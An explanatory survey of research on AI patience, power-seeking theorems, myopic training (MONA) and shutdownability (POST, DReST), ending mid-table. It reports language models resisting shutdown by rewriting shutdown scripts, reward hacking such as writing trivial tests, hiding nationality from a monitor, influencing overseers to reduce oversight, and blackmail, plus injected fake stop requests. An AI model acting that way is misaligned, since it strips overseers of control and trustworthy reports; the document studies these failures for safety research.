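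The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

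An agent can finish a long task even if it places little value on distant rewards. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and gives a reward of 10 at the end, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step. At the start, the reward is worth only about 0.0004 to the agent, but it will still do the task if no alternative is worth more to it. Conversely, an agent that barely discounts future reward will still rarely finish a 1,000-step task if it often makes fatal mistakes.

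A more capable agent can seem more patient, though. A risk of failing at each step lowers the value of a distant payoff just as discounting does. If developers make a model more reliable, it may therefore choose longer projects even though its preferences haven't changed.

### How patient are language models?

Researchers have measured the time preferences of language models with questionnaires designed for people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate $k$, and a payment delayed by $D$ days has the hyperbolic weight $1/(1 + kD)$. The human figures in the table come from an earlier study of heroin patients and a control group.

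| Respondent | Discount rate $k$ | Value now of \$100 in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | \$40 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | \$56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | \$87 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | \$91 |

Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimate that the models' discount rates are 3 to 8 times lower than those of the human controls. The factor of 3 comes from asking Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin patient. Without that persona, the range is 5 to 8.

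A more precise test gave nearly the opposite result. For each question, the researchers varied the later payment until the model switched its choice. The median discount rate was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both higher than the human figure. These medians exclude the questions on which the model never switched, which were 19 of the 27 for Qwen3-8B.

The smaller model did worse when asked to reason first. It had a switching point on only 10 questions, down from 26, and turned down \$620 in a week for \$31 today because the \$31 provided "immediate access to the money". When playing a heroin patient, it chose \$47 now over \$924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was \$925, although it gave almost the same argument for taking the money now both times.

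A discount rate is a useful summary of an agent's choices only if they follow some discount curve. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested this with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and modeled the probability of choosing the later payment as a function of both. An agent that discounts should require a larger premium for a longer wait. Most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B required a smaller premium for longer waits. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly, although it discounted only weakly over short delays.

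The low rates on the questionnaire are therefore poor evidence of patience, because someone who answered at random, or by a rule unrelated to delay, would also get a value of $k$.

### Choosing a payment that comes too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They had models choose between \$20,000 in six months and a sum from \$100,000 to \$500,000 in ten years. Some versions of the question set a deadline by which the payment had to arrive to count. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the smaller payment can arrive in time, so even a perfectly patient agent should choose it.

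Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose the payment that would come too late 47% to 53% of the time. With a two-year deadline, its choice changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options, so it was mostly picking whichever came first rather than weighing the options and finding them close. When the question had no deadline, its choice stayed the same after 92% of swaps, so the model has a fairly stable default that a deadline disrupts.

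Larger models did much better. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the payment that could arrive in time. Some Claude models apparently did so by taking the earlier payment whenever the deadline was under ten years, a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

All these questions are hypothetical. No model received money or had to wait for it, so the answers may reflect what counts as sensible advice. The answers also depend on how the prompt is framed. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt was oriented towards the future. The models that responded correctly to these prompts also tended to favour later rewards when deciding for themselves as AIs.

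### Finding and steering a time preference

If a model's answers are unstable, its internal activity might be more informative. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect choices between sooner and later rewards. They trained probes, estimated each component's influence mathematically, and copied activity from one run into another to see whether the choice changed.

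The methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, just over half of the model's 36 layers. Every method except the probes also picked out the attention component of layer 24, which moves information between tokens. The model's activity represents stated deadlines, from seconds to centuries, roughly in order. The model converts this information into a preference for one option in the few tokens between the user's message and the reply.

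The region isn't specific to time, since probes on layers 19 to 31 could also read, with about 95% accuracy, how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far. Probes read time preference best at layer 26, but steering changed it best in layers 19 to 22, where it raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. Slightly stronger steering made the text worse.

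In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) got larger effects in Qwen3-32B. (Shenk also worked on the study of the smaller model.) They averaged the model's activity over long-term answers, such as "What position we want in 10 years", and subtracted the average over short-term ones, such as "What we can deliver in the next 30 days". They used the difference to steer the model on another task, advising a user whether to take money now or more money later.

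The table shows how many times larger the later payment had to be before the model was indifferent, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years.

| Steering at layer 40 | Multiple needed to wait | Chose the later payment |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly short-term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly long-term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

At a delay of ten years, the later payment needed to make the model wait was more than 56 times as large under short-term steering as under long-term steering. The true gap could be larger, because under short-term steering the model always took the money now, even when the later payment was 100 times as much, the most on offer. Steering in random directions at the same strength had smaller effects, which did not consistently favour sooner or later payments. The strongest steering was very large, though, at 36% to 63% of the size of the model's ordinary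 activity.

Mráz and Shenk warn that the direction may not represent time alone, because long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more urgent and practical. In their last experiment, moderate long-term steering helped the model pass more of the common-sense checks on TravelPlanner, a test of writing multi-day itineraries, while short-term steering made it pass fewer. But writing an itinerary doesn't require the model to give up anything now for a later reward, so the gain may come from a more systematic style of answering, which would fit their warning.

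### From patience to power

A patient agent has more reason to prepare. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, but it can spend ten steps earning nothing to acquire a tool that will let it earn 2 per step forever. The investment pays if

$$\gamma^{10} \times \frac{2}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which holds for any discount factor above 0.933. If acquiring the tool took 100 steps, the discount factor would have to be above 0.993. An agent that doesn't discount but has a fixed lifetime would make the ten-step investment if it had more than 20 steps left.

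Money, computing power and staying in operation are useful for many goals. The worry is that patient agents with very different goals would all seek them, at people's expense. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to get reward from there, over many possible reward functions $R$:

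$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected return from state $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

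The theorems compare actions by shuffling the same rewards among the states and counting the arrangements in which each action is best. Suppose an agent can go left into a dead end, where it stays forever, or right into a hall, where it can stay or go on to a back room and stay there. The three places give rewards of 0, 6 and 10 per step, in some order. Going right is better in three of the six arrangements and going left is better in two, whatever the discount factor $\gamma$. In the remaining arrangement, the dead end gives 6, the hall 0 and the back room 10. The agent that goes right then gets nothing for one step and 10 per step afterwards, which is better than staying in the dead end if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. A patient agent, with $\gamma$ above 0.6, therefore goes right in four of the six arrangements, and a less patient one in three.

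Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first kind holds for every discount factor, but only if the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of those open after the other, as in this example. Such exact symmetry is rare. The second kind covers many more environments but assumes a discount factor of 1, so that only the long-run average reward matters. For most reward functions, an agent with this discount factor will not settle in any one particular state if it could settle in several others. Designers often model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid being shut down.

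The full argument for dangerous power-seeking needs several premises:

1. The agent acts optimally, or nearly so.
2. It gives enough weight to distant rewards.
3. Resources and survival give it more options.
4. Its goals are typical of the shuffled reward functions.
5. Getting those options takes power away from people.

The theorems assume optimal behaviour in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. They don't address how likely training is to produce each reward function, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. They conjecture, but have not proved, that agents with a discount factor near 1 will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

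### Three objections to the power-seeking argument

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems fall well short of supporting fears of a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that AI threatens humanity's survival would require showing that many agents would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered everyone else.

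Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, so they explain why it might be hard to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but they don't show that an agent would try. Turner and colleagues count an agent as seeking power whenever it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, and those goals could be to help people or save whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

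The objection from threat durability is that any danger the theorems reveal may be easy to remove. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states where the agent could settle and the rest of the world has ten, a fully patient agent would prefer Dreamland in 90% of the shuffled arrangements. If most agents really would go there, designers have an easy fix. If agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the argument that they avoid shutdown relied on counting states.

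Defenders of the argument could accept that agents would treat Dreamland like a shutdown. An agent that wants to build factories would value all 90 states equally little, because none of them contains a factory. The conclusion then holds for that agent, but only if we assume that its goals concern the outside world, so it no longer follows from the number of options alone.

Thorstad uses "motivational inertness" to mean that we can't predict how any actual agent will behave from facts about shuffled rewards, because an agent maximises only its own reward function. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he did not come close to having them. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad arrangements without making him more likely to commit a crime.

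This is the most serious objection, because the argument depends on training being about equally likely to produce each of the shuffled goals, and developers try to prevent that. Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well enough to reject badly specified goals. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no. This answer is weaker evidence, because a model's response to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does after training has rewarded something else.

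None of the three objections depends on the discount factor. Patience gives an agent more reason to invest early in power, but whether it uses that power against people depends on its other goals.

### Training that looks only one step ahead

One response is to stop training agents on distant rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions its designers would not want. People may fail to notice such a plan because each step looks acceptable by itself.

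Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest value of $r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which includes all expected later rewards. MONA sets the discount factor to 0 and favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a research project, but the estimate must not depend on what happens after the agent acts.

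In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received reward for valid, correct tests, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two training methods would treat the choice of how thorough to make the tests.

| Tests | Reward for tests | Approval | Reward for code | Ordinary total | MONA total for writing tests |
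|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Trivial | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training and MONA use the same rewards and approval. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. Under MONA, that later benefit doesn't count when the model learns to write tests, so a little approval is enough to favour thorough ones.

The real models behaved in much the same way. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, for example because they all had the same correct output. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests.

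Farquhar and colleagues report the same contrast in two other settings, where MONA prevented behavior that ordinary training produced. In one, a model judged loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its notes and use it in the final decision. In the other, ordinary training taught a simple agent on a grid to block a camera so that it could score twice with blocks meant to score once.

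MONA works only if the approval is independent of actual outcomes. If the overseer instead learned to predict the rewards that followed each action and used $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ as its approval, the MONA objective would equal the ordinary one, even with a discount factor of 0. Trivial tests would then score highest again. Farquhar and colleagues confirmed in experiments that multi-step hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes.

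The method also doesn't stop an agent from earning undeserved reward with a single action, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The agent may try to persuade the overseer that an action will turn out well, because approval counts towards its immediate total. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that it has no incentive to influence later states or rewards.

### What short-sighted training costs

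An agent trained with MONA learns only plans that its overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later called it brilliant. An overseer scoring it in advance would probably have discouraged it. That would have had no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer can't easily tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one, so an agent trained with MONA learns neither.

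MONA's disadvantage probably grows with the length of the task. For a project with hundreds of steps, the overseer has to judge how useful each step is before seeing its results. Developers could group many steps into one, but very long steps are also hard to evaluate. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A developer who doesn't use those checks to reward earlier steps may fall behind one who does. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they consider the present risks limited. They want it ready for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

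Outcome checks are less useful where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives choosing a research direction as an example, and reports that when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Ordinary training is less helpful for such work, so replacing delayed rewards with expert approval might sacrifice less.

### Do short training horizons produce short-sighted goals?

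Training with a discount factor of 0 limits which consequences are rewarded, but it doesn't set the finished agent's goals. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs. Llama's TD-like signal also arose in a network trained only on text.

MONA depends on this difference because it is meant to produce agents that plan ahead in ways people understand. Suppose an overseer approves actions that will help a company over the next ten years. One model might learn to do whatever the overseer approves of now, while another might learn to pursue the company's success in ten years and choose approved actions because they serve that goal. Both would earn the same reward in training as long as the overseer judged their actions correctly. They would behave differently if the second model later found a way to help the company that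 the overseer would reject.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA could still carry out a multi-step hack for reasons that did not come from that training. For example, a developer may have given the model a character with long-term aims. In that case, MONA removes one source of pressure towards multi-step hacks but leaves the aims in place.

Long training horizons don't guarantee far-sighted goals either. Training with a discount factor of 1 counts every reward within a run equally, but gives no reward for anything after the run ends. A model trained on day-long tasks might learn to care about the state of the world years later, or only about finishing the task. Both goals earn the same reward if they lead to the same actions during training.

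None of the studies of time preference varied the training horizon, so they can't settle the question. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with MONA and some with ordinary reinforcement learning at several discount factors. They could then let each copy give up points early in a new task for more points later, with its choices affecting its actual score. They would have to vary the delay separately from the chance of success, since otherwise a copy that had become better at long tasks would look more patient. Some of the later points should also arrive after the longest run used in training, because a model could learn to wait within a run without caring about anything beyond it.

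## Attitudes to shutdown

Shutdown ends an agent's run, so the agent receives none of the reward it expected from continuing. In the simplest model, the reward is 0 at every step after shutdown.

Suppose an agent expects a reward of 1 per step for as long as it runs. There is a 50% chance that somebody will stop it immediately, but the agent can prevent this by giving up 2 units of reward. The table compares this agent with one that discounts future reward more heavily and one that expects to lose 1 per step.

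| | Expects +1, discount factor 0.9 | Expects +1, discount factor 0.5 | Expects −1, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of running on | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Accept the 50% risk | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Pay 2 to prevent shutdown | 8 | 0 | −12 |

The first agent prevents the shutdown because its expected return is 8 if it does and 5 if it doesn't. It doesn't need to fear shutdown to make this choice. The second agent doesn't prevent the shutdown, and the third prefers to be shut down and would give up as much as 5 units of reward to make that certain. If the chance of shutdown and the reward given up to prevent it stay the same, an agent that expects a reward of 1 per step prevents shutdown whenever its discount factor is above 0.75.

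The results depend on where the designer sets zero on the reward scale. Adding the same number to every reward is harmless only if the run never ends. Here, adding 2 to every reward turns the third agent into the first. An agent that seeks shutdown isn't much use either. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design by Martin and colleagues for an agent that seeks a shutdown state it can never leave, and notes that this agent will shut down immediately if it can.

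### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result that doesn't rely on rewards or discount factors. People may press an agent's shutdown button at the next step. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its action affects only the chance of a press. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
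- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to choose now.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between outcomes that it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X instead of Y.

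Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers the outcome in which nobody presses the button, and to cause one if it prefers the outcome in which somebody does.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that this is rare. The theorem also assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one. If it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the reward calculation, the agent is neutral only if it expects exactly 0 from continuing.

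Manipulating a shutdown button usually takes time and energy, but the third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes do so anyway. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now. It will then give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. This requires little patience, since any discount factor above 0.495 is enough. More patient agents will give up more. Myopic training removes this motive to the extent that it produces a short-sighted agent, but Thornley points out that less patient agents are also generally less useful.

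### From resistance to catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He doesn't dispute the proofs, but says they therefore don't show that it would be hard to stop an agent about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting on a walk to leaving it, but drops it when told to.

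A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that continuing may do harm. Suppose the first agent in the table, which expects 10 from running on, also counts harm to people as a loss to itself. If the request leads it to assign a 1% chance to a disaster worth −2,000, running on is worth 10 − 20 = −10, and it prefers to stop. Second, manipulating the button after a request would go against people's wishes. An agent that respects those wishes will object to doing so, and therefore no longer meets Thornley's third assumption.

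Both arguments require an agent that cares about people's welfare or wishes. An agent that wants only paperclips would learn from the request mainly that a shutdown was likely, which gives it more reason to act. The two philosophers therefore disagree mostly about how badly training can fail. Thornley thinks that an agent punished for blocking its shutdown button might learn to avoid only the methods it was punished for, since "button manipulation" covers everything from blocking access to making misleading arguments. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, which is a much larger failure than sometimes disobeying.

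Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar use another theorem to argue that such failures are likely. Like the power-seeking theorems, it compares many possible reward functions, but only those that fit the agent's behaviour in training, and it assumes that each is equally likely. When a patient agent meets a new situation, most of those functions favour staying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because agents carry over what they learn. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one.

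### Dreading a shutdown

An agent dreads a shutdown only if it treats the reward it will miss as a loss, because a reward of 0 gives it nothing to dread. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 earns 1 per step and counts its shutdown as a loss of 10, the value of continuing to run. As in the earlier examples of dread, each step of waiting adds a penalty of 0.2 times the discounted loss ahead. The table shows how dread changes the agent's attitude to a shutdown that is certain to happen.

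| Steps until shutdown | Most it would pay now to cancel, without dread | Most it would pay now to cancel, with dread | Value of running until then, without dread | Value of running until then, with dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.90 | 11.81 | 4.10 | −1.81 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 10.46 | 6.51 | −0.46 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 6.08 | 8.78 | 3.92 |

If the agent can avoid the shutdown, dread makes it resist more strongly. It will give up twice as much reward to cancel a shutdown five steps away as it would without dread, and five times as much to cancel one 20 steps away.

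If the agent can't avoid the shutdown, dread can instead make it stop early. Stopping immediately is worth 0, which the agent prefers to any shutdown due within 11 steps. If the shutdown is further away, the agent plans to keep running until then, but it will stop when 11 steps remain. An agent that foresees its own choices stops immediately, however distant the shutdown, just as it would take a dreaded loss immediately. Even with one step left, continuing would earn it only 1 and cause 1.8 of dread.

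Savouring can strengthen an agent's resistance to shutdown even if the agent doesn't see shutdown as a loss. If the agent also receives 0.2 times its discounted future reward at each step, its reward per step rises from 1 to 2.8, and continuing to run is worth 28. It would then give up as much as 14 units of reward to remove a 50% chance of immediate shutdown, compared with 5 without savouring.

All of these results are derived rather than observed, and the experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail didn't test them. They also depend on what the agent compares the shutdown with. An agent that has always expected its run to end at step 20 may not count the missing rewards after that as a loss, in which case it wouldn't dread the shutdown.

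### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. Under its condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

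Having no preference between a short run and a long one differs from finding them exactly equal. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, a POST agent will not come to prefer a long run to a short one, however much the long run is improved.

Thornley rejects the objection that such an agent would resist shutdown half the time, because real choices rarely settle how long a run will be. Whatever the agent does, it should give every possible length some probability, so its actions only change the odds. He then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. For example, a customer who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the seller to bias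 the spin.

In one example, an agent whose only goal is paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but is more likely to run for longer.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Run lasts one step | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Run lasts two steps | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

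An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares only trajectories of the same length. At both lengths, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is badly wrong.

Thorstad compares this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you will be richer if you don't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley has a reply to a similar case. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. The POST agent has no such preference between two paperclips in a long run and one in a short run, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards.

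A POST agent can still be patient. With some further assumptions, Thornley shows that it adds up its utility for each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose it can earn its user \$1 now, or nothing now and \$3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option gives \$1 in a short run and \$1 in a long one, for a total of \$2. The second gives nothing in a short run and \$3 in a long one, for a total of \$3, so the agent chooses the second. Lowering the discount factor would reduce resistance to shutdown by making the agent short-sighted, whereas a POST agent can still plan ahead.

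### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward that trains agents to satisfy POST. Its name, DReST, stands for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row. On run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns it

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

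Here $a$ is the number of earlier runs with the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by $m$ keeps a long run from earning more just because it offers more coins. Because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the agent earns less for a length it has chosen more than its share of the time.

Suppose $\lambda = 0.9$ and there are two lengths. After a long first run, a perfect second run earns 0.95 if it is long and 1.05 if it is short. An agent that remembered its choices would alternate, so the designer withholds its past choices from it. Over 32 perfect runs, an agent that always picks the same length earns about 15.9, while one that picks each length with equal probability earns about 32.7 on average.

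Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this training carries over to new environments. Their agents collected coins on grids of up to 5 by 5 squares, each with a button that delayed shutdown by a few steps. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They scored the agents on usefulness, which is the share of the available coins an agent collects given the run length it chose, and on neutrality, which is how randomly it chooses that length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one and 1 for an agent that chooses each with equal probability.

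| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were far more neutral than the ordinary agents. They were also more useful on the new grids, though less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random stops agents from fitting the training grids too closely. A neutrality score of 0.75 still allows a clear bias, since an agent that picked one length 79% of the time would score about that.

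Researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. In 100 test questions, the model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The version trained on ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the DReST version 47%. But because 47% is close to half, the DReST version may only have learned to choose at random between any two options that look good.

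A later version of the study, posted on LessWrong as *Towards shutdownable agents*, tests this better. It used two larger models and 500 questions in which influencing the shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length of run. After DReST training, the average probability of choosing to influence the shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing at random would have given a probability near 0.5 for both models.

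The two models answered the control questions differently. Qwen still favoured influencing the shutdown when this improved its score for every length, as a POST agent should. Llama became reluctant to influence it even then, so it seems to have learned to leave shutdown alone rather than to be neutral about it. A probability of 0.30 would also be far too high for a safeguard on a dangerous system.

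### Costs and gaps

Thorstad's main objection to POST is that it can forgo the benefits of longer runs, which are often better for everyone because the agent can do more good in them. On a grid where the delay button gives access to ever more coins, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, so the number of coins it misses can grow without limit. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best run of the length it chose. They acknowledge that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by useful.

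Thornley's reply, that neutral agents can still invest, addresses only part of the loss. A neutral agent would make a long-term investment for its user, but it would not use any resources to make sure it was still running when the investment paid off. For example, if a flat battery counted as a shutdown, a neutral robot would have no reason to interrupt its work to recharge. Designers could try to avoid this by counting only the shutdowns that people order.

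Thornley also discusses cases where a neutral agent might resist shutdown. It might build a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because the site was convenient, which is a reason to have several buttons. It might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence of its own power. Suppose resisting gives the agent 0 paperclips in a short run but 10 in a long one, because an agent able to resist could probably also make more paperclips. Its total over the two lengths is 10, compared with 4 for allowing shutdown, so it resists. But a feeble attempt that succeeded would be even stronger evidence of power, so Thornley expects the agent to put very little effort into resisting. In his example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of a longer run only from 10% to 10.01%.

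New agents are harder to deal with, because POST doesn't stop an agent from creating others that resist shutdown on its behalf. In comments on *Towards shutdownable agents*, its authors accept this but reply that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing, so people would probably notice.

Training could fail to instil POST, just as it could fail to instil good goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil because it is simple and developers can easily check how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to new situations.

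*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority over the task. The agent then considers the task only when choosing among actions that respect the instruction equally well. A finite penalty for disobedience would be less reliable. For example, a penalty of 100 wouldn't deter an agent that received a reward of 1 per step and had a discount factor of 0.999, because removing a 50% risk of shutdown would be worth 500 to it. But with absolute priority, an uncertain agent would give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely.

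### Models told that the next command will shut them down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published the best-known test of shutdown resistance in language models in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Some models did this by rewriting or getting around the shutdown instructions.

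The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time when the researchers told them to complete the problems but did not tell them to allow the shutdown. When a user message asked them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the message said to comply even if that interrupted the task, and 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

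Benavoli and colleagues mention that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most authoritative instructions, than when it came from the user.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the instructions further for three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models they could shut themselves down by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers said the reason for the shutdown was that the model would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

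### Stop requests in the middle of a job

All those results came from one kind of task and from models that have since been replaced. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven newer models on more varied work. It used recordings of coding agents on 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real developer sessions from the SWE-chat collection. Each of the 63,000 tests cut a recording off at one of ten points, inserted one of six requests to stop and logged what the model did next.

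A model can have a good reason to ignore a request to stop, since an attacker could have written it. Models in the study could therefore check a digital signature before deciding whether to stop, postpone or refuse. With this check available, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

They also ran a version without the signature check, and another in which they hid fake requests in files or query results that the model read while working. In that last version, the model is wrong to stop. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

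| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
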